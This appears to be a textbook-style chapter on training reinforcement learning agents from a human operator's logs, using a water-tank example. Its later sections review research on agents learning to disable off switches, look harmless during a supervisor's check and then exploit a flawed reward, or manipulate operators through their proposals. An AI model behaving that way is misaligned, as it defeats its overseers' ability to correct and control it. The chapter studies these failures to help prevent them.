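After a few rounds, the data includes the clone's own mistakes along with the right response to each. The benefit depends on how much reward a single wrong action loses if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Foster and colleagues call the largest such loss μ. With DAgger, the total reward lost grows roughly as μεT, which is far less than εT² if mistakes are easy to put right. In the tank, a wrong move at low or normal loses 10 − 9 = 1. Opening at high loses 10 − (−10) = 20, because nobody can take over after an overflow. DAgger therefore helps least with accidents that happen in a single step.

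Pure shadow training rules out the second step. If the agent proposes *open* at normal while the operator holds, the log records the disagreement, but the level stays at normal. Nobody sees what the agent would have done next at high, and the operator never shows how to recover from there. Engineers could run the agent in a simulator and have the operator label what it does, but many people choose shadow training because they have no good simulator. Engineers could also ask the operator after her shift what she would do in imagined states, but her answers may differ from how she acts at the valve.

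Pomerleau shifted the camera images, as described earlier, to get the missing examples without letting the network drive. He could calculate the right steering for a van that was slightly out of position because he knew the geometry of the camera and the road. A formula for the right correction rarely exists for a chemical plant or a patient.

### Inferring the operator's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the operator's behaviour a sensible choice. The program starts with a candidate reward, computes the best policy for it, and compares that policy with the operator's records. It then adjusts the reward so that the operator's behaviour scores better, and repeats the process. The agent can learn to maximise the resulting reward.

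The main advantage of inferring the operator's goal is that the goal can remain useful after a change that makes copied actions useless. Suppose the waterworks fits a larger inlet valve that raises the level by two states when it opens. An agent that copies the operator would still open the valve when the level is low, and would overshoot. An agent that had inferred the goal of a normal level could learn how the new valve behaves and look for another way to reach it.

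Many different rewards can fit the same records. If the level stays normal for a whole shift and the operator leaves the valve alone, the log fits both a wish to keep the level normal and a wish never to touch the valve. A single record of her opening the valve when the level is low would rule out the second explanation. A reward of zero everywhere fits any log, because it makes every action equally good. The program therefore needs another rule for choosing between explanations. It also has to assume that the operator is fairly good at the job, or it will treat her bad habits as things she wants.

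The method also takes a lot of computation, because each new guess at the reward creates another reinforcement learning problem to solve. An agent that cannot act has to solve these problems in a simulator or in a model built from the operator's log, and the model may mispredict the results of actions the operator never took. The log does shorten the search, because it shows which states a good policy passes through.

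With some methods, an agent learns what a person prefers without anyone writing a reward. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) argues that no one can write a driving reward that produces overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other drivers. In its method, the agent drives a simulated car and a person takes over when necessary. Each takeover raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers that of the action the person rejected. The method also penalises the agent for causing takeovers, because otherwise the agent could learn to drive towards the edge of the road to make the person step in.

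A background agent could compare executed and proposed actions in the same way, but a difference between them would be weaker evidence that the proposal was bad. A person who takes over is objecting to what the agent is doing, while an operator who cannot see the agent's proposals has not rejected any of them. Her action may differ from the proposal only because two valve settings would work equally well and she had to pick one.

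### Where the reward comes from when a person is in control

The simplest rewards come from physical events that sensors can detect. In his thesis, *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, Smart (2002) favours a reward of 1 for a good event such as reaching the goal, −1 for a bad one such as a collision, and 0 the rest of the time. He calls this a *sparse* reward. A *dense* reward gives a useful score at nearly every step, for example by measuring the distance to the goal and the nearest wall. Agents learn faster from dense rewards, but Smart finds them harder to design because the designer has to know what the reward formula does in every situation.

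Driving logs often contain enough information to compute a dense reward afterwards. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, computed one from recordings of human drivers. His formula rewards speed along the intended route and subtracts points for straying from it, for harsh acceleration or turning, and for coming within 2.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead.

Other results appear only later. On a hospital ward, the outcome that matters may be whether a patient has recovered a week after a change of dose. The program has to keep the record open and fill in the reward when the result arrives. It also has to work out which of perhaps a hundred decisions led to the result, which takes far more data than learning from a reward that follows within seconds.

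When no sensor measures success, a person can score the results, or engineers can train a *success detector*, a separate program that learns from labelled examples, such as photographs of parts fitted correctly and incorrectly. Skilled operators produce few failures, so the detector may learn to associate success with the wrong feature. For instance, if an assembly worker always withdraws her hand after fitting a part, the detector might reward any picture without a hand in it.

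A bad reward rule is hard to notice in shadow training. Suppose an engineer at the waterworks wants a reserve of water and changes the rule to give 0 at low, 1 at normal and 2 at high. Holding at high is now worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. Opening the valve at normal is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, while holding there is worth 19. The agent would fill the tank to high and keep it there, where one wrong action would make it overflow. If the agent controlled the valve, the staff would see the level rise. In shadow training the operator keeps the tank at normal, so the recorded reward is still 1 at every step, as it was under the old rule.

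The fault shows in the agent's proposed actions once the log contains enough steps at the high level for the agent to learn their value. Engineers can find it sooner by applying the new rule to old shifts that the operators have already judged, because a night spent at the high level would score twice as much as a good one.

### Comparing cloning with offline reinforcement learning

Guillen-Perez trained both kinds of agent on the same recorded driving, about 200,000 nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One agent learned to copy the drivers' actions, while the other used conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions that the data does not contain. Both had the same network design and drove in a simulator through 1,000 scenes not used in training.

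| | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 17.3% | 31.1% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 54.4% | 4.1% |

The gap is large, but the clone was a weak baseline. It predicted single actions instead of chunks, and because it learned from squared error, it couldn't represent several possible choices. Both agents also received points along the route the human driver later took. A real car would need a navigation system to supply these. Even the better agent failed in nearly half the scenes.

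*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) explains when a reward should help. If the operator acts perfectly and the agent will face the same conditions, no offline method is guaranteed to beat a clone, an agent trained to copy the operator's actions. A reward is more useful when the agent will start from different situations, or when the exact action matters in only a few states. In a wide corridor, for example, many directions lead to the exit. A reward lets the agent learn that they all work, while a clone still tries to match the operator's exact direction. At a narrow doorway, the two methods do about equally well.

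The choice between copying the operator and learning from a reward matters most when the data contains mistakes. Given more records of a flawed operator, a clone only copies the flaws more exactly. An agent with a reward can learn which actions turned out badly. On three simulated grasping tasks, Kumar and colleagues trained a clone on only scripted expert examples, and trained a conservative Q-learning agent on the same amount of data with failed attempts included. The clone succeeded in 15% to 33% of trials and the Q-learning agent in 86% to 92%.

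Human data gave much closer results. The same experiments included recordings of people operating a simulated robot hand:

| Task | Clone | Q-learning, untuned | Q-learning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Moving an object | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Untuned Q-learning did worse than the clone on the first three tasks. After tuning with only the recorded data, it was ahead on one, roughly level on another and still behind on the third. A skilled operator's shift is probably more like these recordings than like a script with deliberate failures, so a reward by itself is unlikely to bring a large gain.

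Training a clone of the operator first makes sense, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for any offline project. If a more complicated method cannot beat the clone, the log may not contain enough information to improve on the operator, or the method may be relying on false value estimates. The comparison needs a simulator or a trial on the real system, since the log alone does not show how either agent would perform.

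### Smart and Kaelbling's robot

The experiments that Smart and Kaelbling published in 2002 are still the clearest demonstration of a reward-based agent that first watches a person and then takes over. They used a B21r, a wheeled indoor robot with a laser range-finder. A separate rule set the robot's forward speed, and the agent learned only how fast to turn. In the first phase, either a person with a joystick or a simple control program drove the robot. In the second, the agent drove and continued to learn. After every five training runs in both phases, the researchers switched learning off and measured the agent's progress by letting it drive from a set of fixed starting positions, so it sometimes controlled the robot even in the first phase.

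In the corridor-following task, the robot had to reach the end of a corridor. The agent received the distance to the end, the robot's position between the walls and its angle to a point 20 metres ahead. The reward was 10 at the end of the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The robot moved faster midway between the walls, so good steering saved time.

In one version, a simple program drove for 30 runs, after which the agent already needed fewer steps than the program's best run. In another, with a longer corridor, a person drove only ten runs. Smart explains that the driver added wiggles and "wrong" actions on purpose, so that the agent would see more of what could happen. These runs took 189 steps on average and 154 at best, while careful driving took 105. By the end of the second phase, the agent's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best that one of the researchers could do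 with the joystick. Training took about two hours in each version.

**Obstacle avoidance.** The robot started about three metres from a target, with one obstacle to avoid. The reward was 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. This task was harder because a robot that narrowly missed the target could wander off, with no walls to guide it back. The agent needed fifteen joystick runs before it could reach the target, and then only from two of the ten starting positions. It soon learned to succeed from all ten, and after about two hours it again matched the researchers' best driving. For comparison, Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot that turned at random, without the obstacle. Fewer than one run in five reached the target within a week of simulated time, and those that did took about six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery lasted.

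In every experiment the agent got slightly worse just after it took control, then recovered. Smart and Kaelbling think this happened because the agent reached situations that the examples had not covered and needed time to learn from them. The drop added a few steps in a corridor at low speed, but it would be dangerous on a system where one mistake can cause an accident.

The results also have limits. The agent controlled only one quantity on a slow robot, and its software guarded against extrapolation error by checking whether each value estimate lay within the range of the recorded data. With two obstacles, the agent never found the target, even after much more training. Smart had no automatic way to decide when the first phase should end, so the programmer set its length in advance. He noted that comparing the agent's choices with the driver's would not help, because the driver was not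 meant to be a good example.

Smart and Kaelbling's remark that the source of the data has no effect "in the limit" holds only if every action continues to be taken in every state. If the operator never opens the valve in the high state, the agent's entry for that action keeps its initial value, however long the shift lasts.

The starting value then matters a great deal. Smart describes a common trick of starting every entry above the highest possible value, so that the agent tries actions it has not tried before. If the tank's entries all start at 20, an agent in control soon opens the valve at high, receives −10 and corrects the entry. A background agent never does this, so the entry stays at 20 and opening the valve at high still has the highest value in the table.

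Before that limit, the source of the data matters. The agent learned faster from ten varied joystick runs than from 30 runs by the control program. Smart changed the program's steering strength from run to run because it would otherwise have always made the same turn at the same angle, and the agent would have had nothing to compare that turn with. A skilled operator behaves more like that fixed program than like the sloppy driver.

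### Is imitation a safer aim than reward?

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, disagree about whether copying people is safer than maximising a reward. Their debate is mostly about systems far more capable than a valve controller, but it is relevant to any plan to train powerful agents by having them watch people work.

One argument for imitation is that it should tolerate small errors in the target better than reward maximisation does. A strong reward maximiser looks for whatever scores highest, so it may find and exploit the error, as the tank's agent did when the rule favoured a high level. A slightly inaccurate copy of a careful person should still be fairly careful, because people tend to settle for a good enough result and avoid drastic steps, and the copy should pick up those habits. The data also counts against dangerous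 explanations of the operator's behaviour. A model in which the operator is secretly working towards some extreme goal predicts extreme actions, so each ordinary shift makes that model less believable.

An imitator can also ask for help. In one proposal, the program estimates how much it would learn from seeing the person's next action. If it would learn very little, it acts as it expects the person would. Otherwise it lets the person choose and learns from the choice. At the waterworks, such an agent might hold by itself when the level is normal but call the operator the first time the level reaches high.

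Critics reply that a program trained to predict people may learn to plan, since people plan. It might become a capable planner before it has learned the operator's limits and values. It could then have aims of its own and still predict the operator well, because it understands what people expect of it. Supporters answer that the operator's records would correct large errors about what people value, and that penalising slow or complicated models would favour plain prediction over hidden planning. No experiment has settled this, and the answer may depend on how the program is trained.

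The other main objection is that imitation may need more data and computing power than reward maximisation to reach the same ability. An accurate copy has to reproduce many things about a person that have nothing to do with the job, whereas a reward maximiser can ignore whatever does not affect its score. If imitation does need more, less cautious developers may build powerful reward maximisers first. Defenders of imitation doubt that the difference is that large, because an agent with ambitious goals would also need a detailed understanding of people.

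Compounding error also weakens the case for imitation. A cloned policy learns the operator's caution only in the situations she encountered, and a mistake may take it into one she never did. Even a perfect copy would share her limits, and people do not always act safely in an emergency they have never faced. Asking the operator for help protects against this only if the agent recognises that the situation is new and she still has time to act.

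## Which action enters the update, and what the agent is led to want

A reinforcement learning update must credit each reward to the action that produced it. Ordinarily there is only one candidate, because the system executes whatever action the agent chooses. In shadow training, each step has both an action the agent proposed and an action the human executed. If the two differ and the update credits the reward to the proposed action, the agent can learn to prefer a bad action because the human took a good one.

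### Storing the proposed action by mistake

Suppose the tank level is high and the background agent proposes *open*. The operator closes the valve, the level returns to normal, and the reward is 1. The correct record is (high, close, 1, normal). If the software stores (high, open, 1, normal) instead, the agent learns that opening the valve at a high level is worth 10 rather than −10.

Even when the clocks are correct, the program can produce the same false record as the two-second clock error described earlier. Reinforcement learning software normally sends the agent's chosen action to the system and saves that action in the replay buffer. If an engineer silences the agent by disconnecting its output and changes nothing else, the program will keep saving the agent's proposals rather than the human's actions.

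The operator closes the valve in the high state whatever the agent proposes, so any proposal there seems to be worth 10. If every entry in the table starts at 0 and the agent always proposes the action with the highest value, the first action it proposes in that state gains value. The agent then keeps proposing that action, so more training only reinforces an arbitrary choice, while the other two entries for that state stay at 0.

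Engineers can find this fault by comparing each stored action with the valve sensor, or by searching the buffer for impossible steps. Comparing the agent's predictions with the rewards that follow would not reveal it. The agent predicts a total of 10 from a high reading, and the rewards do total 10 because the operator is in control.

The false value accurately describes what happens when the agent proposes *open* and a competent operator ignores it. It stops being accurate at handover, because the agent's proposal then moves the valve.

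### A model of actions that differ from the policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse what agents learn when something comes between their choices and the system. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state, the reward rule and the discount factor. They add a function

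$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The result is a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The agent's own policy π is the *virtual policy*, and the behaviour that actually occurs is the *empirical policy*. In an ordinary problem the two are the same. They differ if a safety filter blocks some actions, a person overrides the agent, or a worn motor fails to do what the agent selects. The function can even depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the agent before letting it act.

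An agent has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its score. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives to escape overrides. An agent with an *adversarial state incentive* can improve its score by steering the system to where overrides are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch. An agent with an *adversarial policy incentive* can improve its score by adopting a policy that does not trigger the override, for example by looking harmless to an inspector.

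An agent's incentives depend on what its learning method optimises. *Evolution strategies* test whole policies and keep those that collect the most reward, however they collected it. Q-learning updates its table using the next action with the highest value there. *Sarsa*, named after the five items in its update (state, action, reward, state, action), uses a specific next action instead. When people or machines override the agent, that action could be either the agent's own choice or the one the system carried out. Langlois and Everitt call the first version *virtual Sarsa* and the second *empirical Sarsa*.

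| Objective | Example | Policy that satisfies it | Incentive to escape overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | The best one, given the overrides | State and policy |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The best one if there were no overrides | Neither |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | The best one if there were no overrides | Neither |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | One that allows for later overrides but ignores any at the current step | State only |

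The equation behind Q-learning's update does not contain P_A, so its solution cannot depend on the overrides. The policy that satisfies virtual Sarsa's objective is also optimal for the unmodified system. The equations for empirical Sarsa, however, may have no solution. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the override triggers only if the policy always picks one particular action, and no policy is consistent with the values that result.

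All of these methods except evolution strategies must update the value of the executed action. They differ only in the *next* action they use. A program that saves the proposed action in place of the executed one gets the wrong answer with any of them.

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory in a small environment with a supervised task. The agent chooses between doing the task in a simulation and doing it for real. Completing it properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward rule earns one point more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, at a cost of 3 points. All 100 training runs of each method ended with the same policy:

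| Method | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3, after the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well during the check and exploiting the flaw afterwards. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it is among the preferable methods here, because it exploits the flaw openly and the supervisor can see that the reward rule is wrong.

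### What follows for a silent agent

Langlois and Everitt do not discuss an agent whose choices never reach the system, but their definitions can be extended to it by substitution. Let μ be the operator's policy, and assume for now that she decides from the same state that the agent receives. In pure shadow training,

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \mu(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

The agent's policy has no effect on what happens, so the expected total reward is the operator's, whatever that policy is. A perfect policy therefore scores the same as one that always proposes *open*, and maximising reward gives no reason to prefer either. An evolution strategy would select policies by chance. Policy-gradient methods make a proposal more likely when good rewards follow it, but if they used the proposed actions, their adjustments would cancel out on average.

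Engineers can make the same mistake by hand if they run one version of the agent on Monday and another on Tuesday, then keep the one that was running when the tank did better. They are comparing the operator's work on the two days.

Q-learning still has a useful target, the best policy for the unmodified tank, just as it would if the agent were in control. The operator's data may not contain enough variety to reach that target, but that is a separate problem.

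Using the operator's next action, as empirical Sarsa does, gives the value of her policy instead. Suppose an operator always holds at normal, but at high closes the valve only half the time and otherwise holds. Call the value of a high tank under her control v. Half the time she earns 10, and half the time she earns nothing and is still at high one step later:

$$v = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 9.09$$

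Opening the valve in the normal state leads to the high state and earns no reward, so its value under her policy is 0.9 × 9.09, or about 8.2. Q-learning gives 9 because it calculates the value as if someone will close the valve at the next step.

The agent can still improve on the operator's policy. At high, its table gives 10 for closing and about 8.2 for holding, so an agent that picks the higher value closes at once. This is one step of *policy improvement*. If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the operator's in every state, but it may not be the best possible. Suppose a second pump saves money, but only if someone primes it and then switches it on, and the operator never uses it. Priming the pump and then carrying on as she does would waste effort, so priming has a lower value under her policy. Q-learning can include the later savings in the value of priming,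 provided the log contains both steps.

In pure shadow training, neither incentive to escape overrides can arise under any of these objectives, because the agent's policy cannot affect what the operator does or which states the system enters. This protection lasts only while the agent is separated from the system, whereas Q-learning's indifference to overrides does not depend on that separation.

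### Learning while a person keeps taking over

Researchers have more closely studied the opposite arrangement, in which the agent acts and a person sometimes interrupts. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. These interruptions reduce the reward for going outside, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody meant to change its task.

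"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent should learn neither to avoid the button nor to seek it.

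Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning can have this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not. In their example, an agent can earn 1 point per step on a route where interruptions occur, or 0.9 on a route without any. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 when they occur at least half the time. The second is always worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to take it and avoid interruption. Virtual Sarsa removes the problem by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy.

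The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the probability that it obeys the button starts below 1 and rises slowly towards 1. Shadow training amounts to interrupting the agent at every step from the beginning, with the operator's behaviour as the interruption policy. The agent never chooses the action taken, so the guarantee holds only if the operator keeps trying every action in every state.

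*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) states the requirement on the data more simply. It calls a learning rule *neutral* if interruptions do not affect what the agent learns from a given state and action. The tank's four-item record meets this condition, since closing a valve at high has the same result whoever decided to close it. Adding the operator's next action to the record, as empirical Sarsa does, violates the condition.

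#### The off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The direct path goes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the run ends. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption. The longer path earns more reward on average, but a safely interruptible agent should ignore the button.

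Langlois and Everitt trained agents on this grid with their four methods. The agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press it.

This result depends on which action the program records. If the agent chooses to move and the interruption makes it stay, the correct action to record is *stay*. If the program records the agent's original choice instead, moving appears to fail sometimes in that cell. Q-learning would treat this as a property of the grid and learn that disabling the interruption helps. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can treat some interventions either way. Recording the wrong action can therefore teach the agent a wrong value for the valve and also remove the property that makes Q-learning safely interruptible.

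Ignoring overrides has a drawback, which Leike and colleagues illustrate with another grid. A flask of whisky earns the agent 5 points but makes most of its later moves random, so it struggles to reach a larger reward. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, agents trained with the methods that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and agents trained with the methods that disabled the switch avoided it. Q-learning estimates the value of each state as if the agent will have perfect control from then on, even when that is impossible.

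A background agent trained by Q-learning also learns values that ignore its own mistakes. Suppose that after handover it has a one-in-ten chance of opening the valve by mistake whenever the tank is high, and otherwise acts perfectly. A high tank is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, but the correct Q-learning value is 10. The table would overstate how safe a high level is for this agent.

#### Moving the agent into a simulation

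*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the agent. When a person takes control of the robot, the software switches the agent's sensors and commands to a simulation of the same task, where it continues to earn reward. Afterwards, a frozen copy of the agent drives the real robot back to work while the original stays in the simulation. The original returns only when the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

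This was tested in a grid with a work cell worth 10 points per step and a button that a simulated person pressed from time to time. Pressing it let the person drive the agent away from its work, but the agent could disable the button. Each run lasted 1,000 steps.

| Situation | Total reward | Does the agent learn to disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 9,967 | No |
| Presses begin after training | 5,655 | No |
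| Presses occur during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, with the simulation | 9,967 | No |
| The same, with an immediate return to the robot | 9,758 | No |

The total in the fourth row includes simulated reward because the robot spent 263 steps away from its work. The immediate return looks more secure in the table than it was. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and changed one reward, the agent with an immediate return instead of a staged one disabled the button every time.

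Their agent used Q-learning, so the third row seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof. But the proof depends on the interruption replacing the agent's own action, and here the interruption probably appeared to the agent as a change in its surroundings.

The proposal is less useful for shadow training. It needs a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from reality, and engineers who choose shadow training often lack one. It also discards the operator's actions, which are the data a background agent learns from. Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that the method would fail if an agent could inspect and change the software that redirects its sensors.

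### When the proposals reach the operator

If the operator can see the agent's proposals, whether through a leak or because the plant displays them deliberately, her actions may depend on the agent's policy. Training to maximise reward can then favour proposals that influence her to act in ways that increase the agent's reward.

The cautious operator normally waits for two high readings and closes the valve on the third. If the agent proposes *close* at the first high reading, she waits as usual, which is worth 8.1. If it proposes *open*, the suggestion alarms her and she closes the valve at once, which is worth 10. A method that scores proposals by what happens next will therefore learn to propose *open* when the reading is high. The tank does better, but the agent has learned to alarm the operator, and the same proposal would cause an overflow after handover. Q-learning on executed actions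 avoids this because it credits the outcome to *close*, the action she took.

A clone can have a similar incentive, because its score depends on how well it predicts the operator, and it can raise that score by learning her behavior better or by making her more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in news recommendation. A program that predicts clicks can learn its readers' tastes, or it can change those tastes and drive away the readers who are hard to predict. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

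An incentive can exist without affecting what a program learns. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden*. They call it *revealed* if the program would learn to act on it given enough ability and training. A small change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

They demonstrated this with a game in which cooperating loses the agent half a point now but adds a full point at the next step. The agent cannot see its previous action, and its discount factor is 0, so it should ignore the later point and never cooperate. Simple policy-gradient agents behaved as expected. But many agents learned to cooperate after the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier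 cooperation.

Q-learning also failed in three of five runs without any such selection, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation, and the current step was credited with the point from the earlier one. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore does not reliably stop an agent from learning to influence its future data.

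Engineers at the waterworks select in a similar way if they keep whichever version of the agent was running during the best shifts. If the operator doesn't see the agent's proposals, the agent can't affect the shifts, so the engineers are choosing by chance. If she does see them, the engineers may select the version that influences her most effectively, even though each version learns by a method that ignores its influence on her.

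Krueger and colleagues suggest *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it does not benefit from changes it caused. A company with several waterworks could rotate its agents between them. The method greatly reduced the problem in the game but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also made the readers' interests change faster.

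Training on old data can also restore an agent's incentive to influence people. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines a proposal to train a recommender on predicted clicks instead of real ones, so that it gains nothing by changing users. But if the model predicting the clicks was trained on users' responses to past recommendations, its predictions already include the effects of influencing them. The same could happen at a waterworks with logs from a time when operators saw an agent's proposals. An agent trained on those logs could learn which proposals change what operators do, even if nobody sees its own proposals during training. Engineers should therefore record when proposals were visible and keep those shifts out of the training data.

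The incentive to prevent interventions can also return when the agent controls only part of the plant. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car sometimes brakes, which slows both cars, but never does so when the rear car is too close. The rear car can therefore learn to follow dangerously closely to stop the passenger from braking. Ignoring overrides of the rear car's own actions does not help, because nobody has overridden it. Similarly, if an agent ran one valve while the operator ran another, her reactions would be part of its environment, and it could learn to discourage her from intervening.

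### Training only on hidden answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) offers a remedy for systems whose answers people need to see. An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If investors trust its forecast that a company will do well, the forecast may help make itself true, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy would gain by choosing such forecasts.

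Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. A random process occasionally hides the answer, which they call an *erasure event*. An automatic system then waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for an honest estimate. I_E is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise. When people do see the answer, the reward is 0 whatever happens, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

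Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8. The oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if nobody saw a forecast, but its forecasts remained wrong whenever the public saw them. An oracle trained on published forecasts could instead settle on 10.5 for this company, because publishing that forecast makes the profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

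Pure shadow training resembles a counterfactual oracle whose answers are always hidden. The oracle design becomes useful when a plant wants to display the agent's proposals while it is still learning. The waterworks could show proposals during most shifts, hide them during a randomly chosen one in ten, and update the agent only from the hidden shifts. Learning would take about ten times as many shifts, but the training data would come from an operator working without advice.

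The agent has to be unable to predict which shifts will be chosen. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that the program should produce its output before anyone decides whether to use that case for training. The agent then cannot behave one way when its answers count towards training and another when people see them.

Using more than one agent can undermine the arrangement. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could then be predicting a world that the second has influenced. If the waterworks has one agent for the water level and another for the pressure, it should hide both agents' proposals during the same shifts.

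An operator who has followed the agent's advice for months may keep the habits she learned from it even when its proposals are hidden. A shift with the display hidden shows how she works without it, but not how she would have worked if it had never existed. Records from before the display was introduced are the best comparison, though they gradually become out of date.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the agent's planning model. People can then see every answer, but the method needs a model that predicts what would happen if they did not.

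### From tables to large networks

The exact results for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate value for each state and action. In a neural network, correcting one value changes others, and training may never converge to the solution to the equations. Even in the off-switch grid, Langlois and Everitt saw individual runs of virtual Sarsa switch between pressing the button and ignoring it, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate.

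Researchers also disagree about how to identify incentives. Langlois and Everitt identify them partly with diagrams of which variables affect the reward. Kenton and colleagues show that the same diagram can support different conclusions, depending on how engineers built one of its parts, and they list Langlois and Everitt's work among the applications this puts in doubt. Their criticism doesn't affect the proof that Q-learning's target ignores overrides, which uses only the equation, but it makes the broader claim that a Q-learning agent has no incentive to interfere with its overseers less certain.

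Training selects a network for how it performs on the training data, and many different networks can perform equally well there. One network might propose *close* when the water is high because it tracks the water level, and another because it predicts what the operator will do. Both would make the same proposals throughout a shadow log but could behave differently once the operator left. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that training makes them ignore the consequences of their answers, and that no known training method ensures this.

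Engineers can at least run the actual training program, with the same network and the same code for storing actions, in a simulated grid with an off switch. Leike and colleagues intended their grids as minimal checks of this kind. If the agent learns to disable the switch, the method or the bookkeeping is faulty, and the engineers have found the fault without risking a real tank. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a large network on a real plant has many more ways to affect the people around it.

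## Why an agent that only watches learns poorly, and what helps

Even with accurate records and correct updates, a background agent receives evidence only about the actions the operator took. It still has to assign values to the others, because Q-learning compares every available action in the next state. A table keeps its starting value for any action missing from the log. A neural network instead estimates the value from what it has learned about other states and actions, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

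### How one bad estimate spreads through the tank

Suppose the waterworks replaces the agent's table with a neural network. The operator sometimes opens the valve by mistake when the water level is normal and then closes it when the level is high, but she never opens it when the level is high. The log therefore contains the step from normal to high but no overflow.

Opening at high is worth −10. A network that has learned values of 10 for opening at low and 9 for opening at normal might extrapolate to 8 for opening at high. That estimate is wrong by 18 but harmless, because closing is worth 10 and the agent would still close. However, no record in the log constrains the estimate, so another network trained on the same log might produce 14.

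With an estimate of 14, opening has the highest value at high. The error then spreads to the normal level, where the log does contain data:

$$Q(\text{normal, open}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 14 = 12.6$$

The correct value is 9. Holding at normal is worth 10, so opening now has the higher estimate. The next update raises the estimate for holding as well, because it assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action afterwards:

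$$Q(\text{normal, hold}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 12.6 = 12.34$$

Opening still has a higher estimated value than holding, and further updates change neither number as long as the network's estimate stays at 14. If this agent were in control, it would open the valve at normal, open it again at high and flood the room. Starting from normal, it would earn 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, compared with 10 for holding.

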